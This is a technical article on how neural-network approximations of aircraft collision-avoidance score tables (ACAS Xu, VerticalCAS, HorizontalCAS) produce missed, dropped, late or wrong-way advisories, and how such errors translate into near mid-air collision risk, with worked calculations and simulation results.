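# Advisory failures in neural collision-avoidance controllers and their consequences for safety

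## What a collision-avoidance advisory is and how a neural network chooses one

An airborne collision-avoidance system is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision. Airspace design and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart. When both have failed and an impact may be less than a minute away, equipment on board works out an escape manoeuvre and shows it to the pilot as an instruction called an advisory. In airliners, hand-written rules choose the advisory. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a very large table of scores computed in advance. For about a decade, researchers have also tried to replace the table with small neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose parameters a computer adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. The networks are compact and fast, but they reproduce the table imperfectly, and a mismatch at the wrong moment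 can leave two aircraft on a collision course or put them on one.

The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. Collisions are too rare to serve as a measure of safety: Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. Analysts instead count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which occur when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same moment. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The definition also lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point.

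### TCAS II and ACAS X

The conventional system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, extends both flight paths in straight lines, and intervenes when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. To choose an advisory, it first compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and selects the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives the required separation. For example, if 400 ft is required and "do not climb" would give less, but a descent at 1,500 ft/min would give enough, TCAS II advises that descent.

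The crew fly the manoeuvre given in the advisory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, calls an immediate and correct response "essential". Pilots give the advisory priority over instructions from air traffic control, and controllers stop giving separation guidance once they know a crew is following one. These procedures exist for good reason, but they also keep the controller, the person on the ground best placed to correct a wrong advisory, from doing so.

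TCAS II alerts too often in crowded airspace, and its rules interact so closely that a small change can shift the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. These weaknesses led to its successor, ACAS X. The FAA has funded ACAS X since 2009, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air-traffic organisation. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, issues climb and descend advisories like those of TCAS II. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also issue turn advisories, and a remote pilot receives the advice.

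### The advisories and the variables behind them

Much of the research on neural controllers uses VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source stand-ins for ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built them in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because parts of ACAS X were still in development and closed to the public. Early prototypes of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu inspired the two systems, which Julian and Kochenderfer call notional, so a flaw in VerticalCAS is not evidence that ACAS Xa has the same flaw.

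Once a second the controller produces one advisory from a fixed list.

| Controller | Advisory | Instruction to the ownship |
|---|---|---|
| Turns (ACAS Xu, HorizontalCAS) | Clear of conflict | No avoiding action |
| | Weak left, weak right | Turn at about 1.5° per second |
| | Strong left, strong right | Turn at about 3° per second |
| Climb and descent (VerticalCAS) | Clear of conflict | No avoiding action |
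| | Do not climb, do not descend | Stop any climb, or any descent |
| | Descend, climb | At least 1,500 ft/min |
| | Strengthen descent or climb to 1,500 | The same rate, reached with a harder pull |
| | Strengthen descent or climb to 2,500 | At least 2,500 ft/min |

That makes five turn advisories and nine vertical ones. Any output other than clear of conflict is an alert.

The turn controller takes seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing from the ownship's nose, its heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and tau, the number of seconds until vertical separation is lost. Tau is the controller's only information about the vertical situation. If the intruder is 1,200 ft above a level ownship and descending at 20 ft per second, the two come within 100 ft vertically after 55 seconds, so tau is 55. The vertical controller takes five inputs: the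 height difference, the two vertical rates, the previous advisory, and a tau that counts down to the loss of horizontal separation. The previous advisory is included to keep the advice consistent. A pilot who hears "climb" and then "descend" a second later will soon stop trusting the advisories.

### How the score table comes about

ACAS X models the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model has states (every combination of the variables above, on a grid), actions (the advisories), a probability for each state that might follow an action, and a reward for each step. Designers set the rewards to reflect their priorities, with a large penalty for an NMAC and much smaller penalties for issuing any alert or for a reversal (a switch to the opposite direction).

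The calculation runs backwards in time. When tau is zero the outcome is plain: the aircraft are either too close or far enough apart. One second earlier, the program takes each advisory in turn, lists the states it could lead to, weights the best score available in each of them by its probability, and adds the immediate reward. It then moves back another second and does the same again. In symbols, the score Q of advisory *a* in state *s* is

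$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where R is the reward, T the probability of reaching the next state *s′*, and γ a discount factor that keeps the sum from growing without limit. The "max" assumes that the controller will go on to choose well. A score is therefore a forecast of how the rest of the encounter will go if this advisory comes now and the best ones follow.

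VerticalCAS, for example, uses a simple uncertainty model. The ownship's acceleration takes its middle value with probability one half and each of its two extremes with probability one quarter, and the same is true of the intruder's. Each advisory can therefore lead to nine possible next states. The grid has about 36 million states, and a computer calculates the scores within minutes.

All of this happens on the ground. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state, looks up the score of each advisory and issues the one with the best score. In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reported an example from an FAA contractor in which staying silent scored 0.8 and levelling off scored 0.1, where lower is better, so the advisory was to level off. Because sensor readings contain errors, ACAS X spreads its estimate over several possible states and averages their scores. With several intruders, it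 scores each advisory against each one and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. Both procedures need the full set of scores, so researchers usually train networks to reproduce the scores and not just the winning advisory.

By this logic, giving no advisory can be correct even when a collision threatens. Katz and colleagues describe a region of the optimal policy, just before impact, where the best action is no advisory because neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent the collision. Further from impact, when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait a few seconds until it becomes clear which will end up above the other.

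### Why researchers turned to networks

The full turn table for ACAS Xu took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version 180 times smaller, which omitted states in regions where the scores vary smoothly. It still held five scores for each of 120 million states and needed more than 2 GB. An ordinary computer could hold that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so they wanted something under 120 MB that would run on equipment already approved. Limited memory is still the argument for compressing the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) give 512 MB as the capacity of the latest flight management computers from one large manufacturer.

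The argument is weaker for vertical advice. Julian and colleagues noted that an ordinary compression method had been adequate for the tables of an early version of ACAS Xa, but that the tables for turn advice were too large for it.

Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. But it was fifty times slower than a table lookup, a serious drawback because the system may have to handle up to thirty intruders within one second. So they divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of tau. Only one network has to run for any given state, which eliminated the slowdown.

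Each network takes the five remaining variables (distance, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds) and passes them through six layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer outputs five scores. In training, a computer compares these with the table's scores and adjusts the weights, with an extra penalty for errors that could change which advisory is chosen.

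Each second, the equipment measures the encounter, selects the network that matches the current tau and the last advisory, computes a score for each of the five advisories, and issues the one with the best score. That advisory then helps determine which network runs a second later, so an error at one step can cause a different network, with different tendencies, to run at the next.

Most papers, including the one by Julian and colleagues, describe the advisory with the highest score as the one chosen. In the released ACAS Xu networks, on which much of the verification research relies, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The two conventions differ only in sign, as a reward differs from a cost, but a tester who takes the maximum of a released network's outputs will mistake the worst advisory for the chosen one.

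The open-source systems follow the same plan. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of tau, and treats both aircraft's speeds as fixed. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one per previous advisory. They reduce storage from the table's 1.22 GB to 103 KB and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer achieved part of this reduction by dropping the intruder's vertical rate from the inputs, so these networks apply only to intruders in level flight.

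### What is in service in late 2026

Most collision-avoidance systems in use on aircraft still choose advisories with rules. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL counted at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS II, which is rule-based. ACAS X, as defined in the standards, uses a numeric lookup table.

Regulators now allow ACAS Xa, but few have adopted it. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, allowed it under international standards in November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. A European Union (2025) regulation lets larger aeroplanes carry it instead of the current TCAS II, effective 10 March 2025 according to FlightGlobal. Yet Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification more than three years after the American standard took effect. In April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped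 aircraft would fly in Europe, since some components still lacked approval. The February text of the US House of Representatives' *ALERT Act* (2026) would set up a committee to develop recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa. It is unclear whether any airline now flies with the system.

ACAS Xu is further from routine use. Its technical standard dates from December 2020, but Europe had not approved it by April 2025, and the new European equipment rule excludes uncrewed aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reported that FAA equipment standards in force since February 2026 include radar functions meant to support ACAS Xu.

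No certified collision-avoidance system is known to use a neural network. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues described networks as one way researchers have explored to compress the table, and they expected that certifying such systems would need new regulatory processes. Christensen and colleagues reviewed the field in August 2026 and found that developers had fitted machine learning into conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, and only for selected applications. According to Maggard, collision-avoidance software must meet level B, which is one step stricter, if an undetected failure could produce a missing or incorrect advisory. Because no network is in service, there is no accident record, and what is known about how these controllers fail comes from simulation, mathematical analysis and, by analogy, conventional systems.

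### How an advisory can fail

In a missed alert, the ownship's display stays at clear of conflict throughout an encounter that needs an advisory, such as when two aircraft thirty seconds apart approach head-on at the same height. In a dropped alert, the controller issues an advisory but returns to clear of conflict while the intruder is still closing. For example, the ownship may have already started a hard right turn on the controller's advice when the alert drops. The remote pilot then levels the wings and steers back towards the original course, which renews the conflict. If the alert resumes, the result is a split advisory, and some of the time for escape has been lost.

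A wrong-way advisory moves the ownship towards the intruder's path. For example, the controller might issue a climb advisory when the intruder is flying level 200 ft above. Without the advisory, the two aircraft would have passed 200 ft apart, which is close but outside the limits of an NMAC. If the pilot complies promptly, the climb removes that separation.

An advisory can also fail because it comes too late or is too weak, even if its direction is correct. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and a "climb" advisory appears eight seconds before they meet. If the pilot needs five seconds to react, the ownship has three seconds to climb. At 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft per second, it gains at most 75 ft, and the encounter still counts as an NMAC. A weak turn fails in much the same way when the geometry requires a strong one. The FAA's classification, as Maggard describes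 it, treats a late advisory as a missing one.

Needless alerts are a familiar problem with conventional systems. For example, an airliner may be climbing to level off 1,000 ft below another, as air traffic control intended, when the crew gets an alert to stop the climb early. Rosenkrans, reporting on a 2014 safety forum, wrote that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts arise between aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated. Such alerts distract crews and reduce their trust in the system. They can also do direct harm. EUROCONTROL describes pilots who flew through their assigned altitude while following advisories from an earlier version of TCAS II, often triggering a new alert in another aircraft above or below.

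## How an error in the network becomes a collision

A neural controller's failure begins with a small error in the network's scores. Few of them match the table exactly, but the best advisory usually still ranks first, so the errors have no effect. When a different advisory ranks first, the controller issues the wrong one, and the ownship spends seconds flying the wrong way or taking no evasive action. Whether an NMAC follows depends on how much time the ownship had to spare.

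### Where the errors come from

Julian and colleagues found that in many states of the ACAS Xu table the best and second-best advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them. When trained with a standard penalty, which treats all errors alike, a network gave the table's turn advisory in only 72–74% of the states where the table advises a turn. Adding an extra penalty for errors that could change the advisory raised the share to 90–94%. After four days of training, their large network still gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of all states.

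Mismatches between the table and the networks tend to appear at the borders between advisories. Values in a table can jump sharply between neighboring entries, but the networks are continuous functions, so they turn the jump into a slope. This slightly shifts the point where the preferred advisory changes. The ACAS Xu table has an especially sharp jump where a penalty on ending alerts early begins, and the networks blurred it badly.

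At some borders between advisories, even a tiny shift is an error. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) examined an early version of VerticalCAS and found places where the states in which climbing is dangerous meet the states in which descending is dangerous at a single point. No third advisory is safe there. To avoid an error, the network would have to switch from climb to descend at exactly that point, but an approximation will always miss by some amount.

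Angle inputs introduce another kind of discontinuity. The bearing to the intruder runs from −180° to 180°, and both ends mean "directly behind". When an intruder crosses behind the ownship, its bearing may change by only a degree or so, but the network's input jumps by almost 360°. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found a simulated encounter in which the bearing went from −179.29° to 179.39°, a real change of 1.3°. In the same second, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They consider the jump the likely cause.

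Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in their own turn networks, which typically had more mismatches than the vertical ones across the many designs they compared. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly through 180°. Their final networks complicate this explanation, because the turn networks, each the best of five training runs, disagreed with the table in 0.35% of states, while the vertical networks, which have no angle inputs, disagreed in 2.23%. The jump therefore affects few states, though an overtaking intruder can easily pass through them.

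Engineers can also introduce errors when they shrink a network after training. Julian and colleagues tried shrinking their large network to speed it up. They repeatedly removed the 2% of connections with the smallest weights and retrained the rest.

| Connections removed | Effect on the large ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|
| 40% | Minor changes in advice |
| 60% | Score error and share of wrong advisories both double (to roughly 4% wrong) |
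| 80% | Drastic changes in advice |

The changes were scattered across the whole range of encounters, since a weight in an early layer influences every later calculation. A tester therefore cannot recheck only one part of the state space after pruning. Work cited by Julian and colleagues found that image-recognition networks can lose about 90% of their connections without harm, so this network could spare a much smaller share. They abandoned pruning and used the 45 small networks instead. A memory fault can also change a network's weights, though by accident.

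Even a network that matched the table perfectly would sometimes receive the wrong inputs, because sensor noise shifts the measured state. Near a border between advisories, a small shift can change the output. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) searched one ACAS Xu network for such cases. It sorted known states into clusters that share a correct advisory, then used a verification tool to look for nearby inputs with a different output. It examined the 40 densest clusters and confirmed that 18 contained no such inputs. In four others it found wrong advisories, even after restricting the search to shifts that the network's developers considered meaningful. Some of these advisories were strong left where strong right was correct.

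Julian and Kochenderfer saw a similar effect in HorizontalCAS. When they allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, they found many small regions where the networks could output both strong left and strong right advisories. HorizontalCAS also loses precision by rounding tau down to the nearest value that has a network, so when tau is 59 seconds, it runs the network trained for 40 seconds.

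### Why an error rate is not a collision risk

Researchers usually summarise all this as the share of table states in which the network and the table choose the same advisory.

| Networks | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|
| Large ACAS Xu network (Julian and colleagues) | 97.98% |
| HorizontalCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | 97.9% |
| VerticalCAS, level intruder (Julian and Kochenderfer) | 94.9% |
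| HorizontalCAS (Christensen and colleagues) | 99.65% |
| VerticalCAS (Christensen and colleagues) | 97.77% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce only the winning advisory, which is easier than reproducing all the scores. As a result, their outputs no longer support the ACAS X methods for handling sensor error and several intruders. Even a high percentage of agreement can leave many errors, since 2.23% of the VerticalCAS table is about 800,000 states.

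The 94.9% agreement figure weights every state in the table equally, although aircraft meet some states often and others almost never. It covers only the table's grid points, while real encounters mostly fall between them, and it averages over states that need an alert and states that do not. The remaining 5.1% is therefore not the chance of failure. If the large ACAS Xu network followed the pattern that Julian and colleagues saw when they compared training penalties, it was wrong in 6–10% of the states that call for a turn, several times its overall error rate.

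Many mismatches between the network and the table are harmless because either advisory would work. Where two advisories have nearly equal scores, the table predicts nearly equal outcomes. For instance, if an intruder is directly ahead and still far away, a left turn and a right turn may both clear it easily. A network that picks left where the table picks right is then counted as wrong even though its choice is safe.

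A distant intruder also leaves the controller time to recover from an error. Julian and Kochenderfer tested how long HorizontalCAS could ignore an intruder and still avoid it, assuming fixed speeds and an intruder flying straight. They proved that no NMAC would follow if the controller began to act while the intruder was still outside a circle 6,800 ft in radius, centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship. When they reduced the radius to 6,000 ft and centred the circle 4,000 ft ahead, the proof failed. Under these assumptions, missing an alert outside the larger circle does no harm by itself, provided the advice is correct from then on.

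Gopinath and colleagues consulted specialists about the wrong advisories reported in *DeepSafe*. The specialists accepted them as genuine errors but, here too, described them as border cases of little importance. They were judging single advisories, however, and nobody simulated the encounters that might follow.

The table is itself imperfect, and some of a network's mismatches with it are improvements. Between grid points, the ACAS Xu table uses the scores of the nearest entry, while a network interpolates smoothly. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the large network, with a 2.02% mismatch rate, had an NMAC probability of 1.27 in 10,000, compared with 1.55 in 10,000 for the table. In one encounter from a later set of simulations, networks alerted seven seconds before the table would have and prevented an NMAC.

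A low error rate is not reassuring, because the remaining errors can occur where they are most dangerous. Julian and colleagues (2019) searched only slices of the state space where a given advisory is dangerous and a safer one exists. In 3,957 of 42,032 searches, about 9.4%, the VerticalCAS networks gave the dangerous advisory somewhere in the slice. This percentage is not a collision risk, since one bad point is enough to count a whole slice, and many of the points lay on borders that no network could reproduce exactly. But it shows that networks with good average agreement can still err in states where the choice of advisory matters.

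### How much time an error can cost

A wrong advisory does its damage by using up time. How much an encounter can afford follows from the motion of the aircraft. Suppose the ownship and the intruder are flying level at the same height, the intruder stays level, and the correct advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft per second. VerticalCAS assumes that the ownship accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², until it reaches that rate. If *v* is the target rate, *a* the acceleration and *T* the number of seconds from the start of the pull, the height gained is

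$$h(T) = vT - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

once the aircraft has reached its target rate, which takes 3.1 seconds. The first term is the height it would gain if it climbed at full rate from the start. The second is what it loses while speeding up, about 39 ft.

To avoid an NMAC, the ownship must gain 100 ft before the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. Setting *h* to 100 gives *T* = 5.6 seconds. Adding the standard assumption of five seconds for the pilot to react brings the total to 10.6 seconds.

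If the alert is due when tau is 15 seconds and comes on time, the ownship gains 211 ft. If the alert comes four seconds late, the ownship gains 111 ft, which is just enough to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If it comes five seconds late, the ownship gains 86 ft, and the encounter is an NMAC.

Fifteen seconds is a realistic figure, though it comes from the conventional system, TCAS II. A guide to that system on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, lists the value of tau at which an advisory is due at each height. The last column below gives the result of the same calculation for each value.

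| Height of the ownship | Advisory due at | Longest delay, in whole seconds, that still allows 100 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 4 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 20 s | 9 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 14 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 19 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 35 s | 24 s |

So the same network error could be harmless in cruise and cause an NMAC on approach to an airport. The figures are only a rough guide. ACAS X has no fixed thresholds, because the scores determine when it alerts. TCAS II measures the time to closest approach, which comes after the aircraft are already within 500 ft of each other, so its true margins are a little smaller, by half a second if the aircraft are closing at 1,000 ft per second. TCAS II is designed to provide at least 300 ft of vertical separation, and in the lowest band a standard climb from level flight provides less than that even when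 the alert is on time.

A late alert and a slow pilot response both reduce the time left to avoid a collision. At low height, an alert two seconds late and a pilot response three seconds slower than assumed would together exhaust the margin, although neither would alone. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a delayed response could "negate" the protection TCAS gives.

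The controller can make up for some of the delay by strengthening its advisory. According to the FAA, TCAS II checks the strength of its advisory every second and can raise a climb from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min. For the stronger rate, VerticalCAS assumes a harder pull of a third of gravity. In the case where the alert came five seconds late, five seconds were left for the climb. If the controller strengthens that alert before the pilot has begun to move, and the pilot flies the stronger climb from the start, the ownship gains 127 ft instead of 86. That is enough, but only if the same network that gave the weak first advisory strengthens it in time.

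A wrong-way advisory is worse than no advisory because the ownship must first undo the motion it has begun. If it is already descending at 1,500 ft/min when the correct climb advisory arrives, its vertical speed has to change by 50 ft per second, compared with 25 for a level aircraft. Even pulling up harder than the level aircraft, it takes 8.7 seconds to rise 100 ft above the height where the reversal starts, compared with 5.6 seconds from level flight. It has also lost height before the reversal, which could put it closer to an intruder below.

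### Isolated and persistent errors

How long an error lasts matters more than the fact that it occurred. Suppose an uncrewed ownship that obeys at once is climbing steadily at 25 ft per second. A faulty "descend" makes it accelerate downwards at *a* for *n* seconds, after which the correct advisory brings it back to its climb at the same acceleration. Its speed falls behind by *an* and takes another *n* seconds to recover, so the height lost is

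$$\Delta h = a n^2$$

as long as *n* is no more than about six seconds. One wrong second costs 8 ft, three cost 72 ft and five cost 201 ft. The first is a nuisance, and the last is twice the vertical limit of an NMAC. With a crew on board, a one-second error might have no physical effect at all, since a pilot who needs five seconds to react may never act on it.

Julian and colleagues (2019) allow for such recoveries by treating an advisory as acceptable, or "safeable", if the aircraft could follow it until the next update, one second later, and still avoid an NMAC through the strongest reversal or strengthening available. This standard is sensible for a single error, but it relies on the next advisory being right.

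A wrong advisory often lasts for more than one second. The network always gives the same advisory for the same inputs, and the inputs change only slightly from one second to the next, so if the advisory is wrong in one state, it is probably wrong in the next. The error lasts as long as the encounter stays in the faulty region. If errors instead occurred independently in 2% of seconds, the probability of five in a row would be about one in 300 million.

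How long the aircraft stay in a faulty region depends on the geometry of the encounter. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used speeds of 200 ft per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. At those speeds, aircraft meeting head-on close at 385 ft per second and would leave a faulty region 2,000 ft deep after about five seconds. If the ownship is slowly overtaking the intruder, they close at 15 ft per second and could stay in the region for more than two minutes. A slow overtake leaves more time to escape, but the network may give the same wrong advice throughout.

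An error can also outlast the state that caused it, because the previous advisory helps determine which network runs next. The trace published by Bak and Tran shows this in the encounter where the bearing jumped past 180°. Two seconds before the flip, the intruder was almost directly behind, at a bearing of −177.9° and on a parallel course, and the controller advised weak left. One second after the flip, the right turn had brought the bearing back to −177.4°, and the courses were parallel again. The geometry was nearly the same as three seconds earlier, but the intruder was 837 ft closer. The previous advisory was now strong right, so a different network was running. It advised strong right again, and did so every second until the aircraft were 471 ft apart, even though the bearing had been on the far side of the jump for only one second. The shorter distance may also have contributed.

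Pilot delay can produce a third kind of persistent failure, in which each advisory makes sense when the controller issues it. Julian and Kochenderfer considered pilots who might still be following an advisory up to three seconds old. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the controller advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship rises above the intruder, so the controller now advises a climb. By then the pilot may have started to descend. The pilot can keep lagging behind the controller's advisories in this way until the aircraft collide.

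To break the cycle, Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that allows one reversal and then holds the current direction. With this rule, they found no remaining path to an NMAC for VerticalCAS with the three-second delay. But if the first reversal is itself the error, the rule prevents its correction. In Bak and Tran's encounter, the flip from left to right was the first reversal, so a similar rule for turns would have blocked the correction back to the left.

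## Missed alerts and alerts dropped to "clear of conflict"

When Julian and colleagues searched the VerticalCAS networks for avoidable dangerous advice in 2019, the advisory was clear of conflict (COC) in about two thirds of the cases they found. The ownship needed a manoeuvre and still had time for one, but the controller advised none. Poor training of the network is one possible reason. The score table also sometimes gives COC the best score, and designers deliberately suppress alerts near the ground.

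### When the score table favours silence

Every alert has a cost in the table, so COC wins unless an alert reduces the risk enough to justify that cost. For a single, final decision, the condition for alerting is roughly

$$C_N\,(p_{\text{COC}} - p_{\text{alert}}) > C_A$$

where *C_N* is the penalty for an NMAC, *C_A* is the cost of an alert, and the two *p*'s are the probabilities of an NMAC with COC and with the alert. Suppose an NMAC costs 100 times as much as an alert. The alert then has to lower the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Far from the intruder it may not, because an alert a few seconds later would work just as well.

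The same arithmetic can make the controller end an alert too soon. Once a turn has opened a gap between the aircraft, another second of alert gains little, and the scores are calculated on the assumption that the controller will alert again if the conflict returns. When that happens, the result is a split advisory. In their 2018 work on ACAS Xu, Julian and colleagues found that the table split many of its alerts, and they trained their later networks on a revised table.

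### The penalty for ending an alert early

To discourage early endings, the ACAS Xu table lowers the score of COC when the previous advisory was an alert and the two aircraft, if both flew straight on, would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Let **r** be the intruder's position relative to the ownship and **w** its relative velocity. The time to closest approach and the distance at that moment are

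$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r} + t^*\mathbf{w}|$$

and the penalty applies if *d* is less than 4,000 ft. HorizontalCAS has a similar penalty for COC after a turn advisory while the aircraft are still on a collision course.

This rule makes the scores change abruptly between nearby states. Suppose two aircraft are flying in opposite directions at 200 and 185 ft per second, with the intruder 20,000 ft ahead and 52 seconds from closest approach. COC carries the penalty if the intruder's track lies 3,900 ft to one side of the ownship's, but not if it lies 4,100 ft to one side. On a map of intruder positions, the penalised states form a long band with sharp edges. Far from the ownship, COC scores about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. For comparison, the typical error in the large network's scores, measured against the table before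 its revision, was 0.92.

The NMAC penalty creates no such edges because it also lowers the scores of states leading up to an NMAC, and this effect fades gradually with distance. The COC penalty stays inside its band because the controller incurs it only once. After a single COC, the previous advisory is no longer an alert, so the rule does not apply.

The small networks reproduced the band badly, especially far from the ownship. If a network scores "clear of conflict" (COC) too high inside the band, COC can outrank the turn, and the alert drops while the aircraft are still converging. Scoring COC too low outside the band can prolong an alert unnecessarily. The errors also extended beyond the edges of the band, since the network uses the same weights to compute scores everywhere.

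Julian and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the training scores, trained the networks on the smoother scores that remained, and then used the formula above to apply the penalty to the networks' outputs. The fit improved, even at close range. Checking the network alone is no longer enough, though, because the advisory also depends on the penalty calculation, which needs its own safeguards. For instance, the formula divides by zero when both aircraft have the same velocity.

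### What the simulations showed

Julian and colleagues simulated two sets of encounters, one before and one after revising the table. The NMAC figures for the first set appeared earlier, and the table below adds the other measures.

| Controller | Encounters simulated | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alert rate | Reversal rate | Split rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | Not reported |
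| Large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | Not reported |
| Revised score table | 10 million | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 small networks | 10 million | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| The same, with the COC penalty applied outside the networks | 10 million | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| The same, also trained with online costs | 10 million | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

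The first array of small networks had 25% more NMACs than the table it was meant to reproduce. Moving the COC penalty outside the networks removed about three quarters of that excess. This step changed only how the networks learned and applied the penalty, so it is good evidence that the badly fitted band caused much of the excess.

This explanation may not fully account for the rise in the alert rate from 56.7% to 61.0%. The networks that decide on a first alert, when the previous advisory is COC, never had the penalty in their training scores, so moving it should not have made first alerts more common. If the rate measures time spent in an alert, the improved networks would raise it by ending fewer alerts early. If it measures the share of encounters with at least one alert, some of the improvement must have another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

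The split rate is a poor guide to safety here. The first array split fewer alerts than the table did, 7.0% against 9.7%, but allowed more NMACs. A low split rate can mask both missed and dropped alerts, because an alert that never starts, or that drops and never resumes, does not count as split.

### Online costs

After moving the penalty, Julian and colleagues still saw more reversals than they expected. The cause was a set of adjustments, called online costs, that ACAS Xu applies to the scores in flight so that designers can tune the system without recalculating the table. One important online cost lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" (COC) and weak turns when the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that strong alerts do not end too early.

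These online costs affected the networks' advisories less than the table's, because the extra training penalty on errors that could change the advisory had widened the gap between the networks' best and second-best scores. Suppose the previous advisory was strong left, and the table scores weak left at −2 and strong left at −3. An online cost of 2 lowers weak left to −4, so the strong turn continues. If a network scores the same two advisories at −1.5 and −4, the cost lowers weak left only to −3.5, which is still the higher score, so the strong turn ends early.

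To correct this, Julian and colleagues first applied the online costs to the table and identified the best resulting advisory. In training, they treated that advisory as the one the network should rank first. The resulting networks had 1.451 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. Over ten million encounters, that is a difference of about 20 NMACs, which could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that the networks are as safe as the table than that they are safer. Reversals were still more frequent than with the table.

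The correction trains the networks for one set of online costs, so a designer who later changes those costs may have to retrain the networks. With a table, the same change takes effect immediately.

### How one second of silence can lead to more

Dropping an alert changes how the next advisory is scored. Far from the intruder, "clear of conflict" (COC) scores −15 or lower inside the penalty band as long as the previous advisory was an alert. One second after a drop, the geometry is almost the same, but COC scores about zero because the previous advisory is no longer an alert. The penalty for staying silent has nearly disappeared just when the controller most needs to resume the alert. This happens even in a perfectly reproduced table, but a controller using that table seldom drops an alert by mistake because the penalty discourages the first COC.

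In VerticalCAS, a drop to COC also makes the strongest advisories temporarily unavailable. To avoid confusing pilots, the system does not allow a strengthened climb or descent immediately after COC. For a climb, it must first advise 1,500 ft/min, then the same rate with greater acceleration, and only then 2,500 ft/min.

Suppose the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min on a plain "climb" advisory and needs the strongest climb. If the controller keeps the alert on, it can give the intermediate advisory now and the strongest one a second later. If it drops the alert to COC now, it can give the strongest climb only after three seconds at the earliest, which is two seconds later than without the drop. The two climb rates differ by about 17 ft per second, so the delay leaves the ownship 33 ft lower even if the pilot keeps climbing throughout, which is a third of the vertical limit for an NMAC. The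 ownship loses more height if the pilot levels off on seeing COC.

In a missed alert, the previous advisory is already COC, so the controller keeps running the same network every second. It issues no alert until the encounter reaches a geometry where that network alerts. By then, a plain climb or descent may be too weak, and the controller cannot issue a stronger advisory until at least the next step.

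### Silence when a collision looks unavoidable

The condition for alerting also explains why an optimised controller gives no alert just before an unavoidable NMAC. The probability of an NMAC is then nearly the same with or without an alert, so alerting would incur a penalty while barely reducing the risk.

This is reasonable only if the model includes everything that matters. If the penalty is the same for aircraft that pass 90 ft apart as for aircraft that collide, the table assigns no value to the last few feet of separation, which could save both aircraft. The model may also be wrong about what the ownship can do, or about the intruder, which might manoeuvre too.

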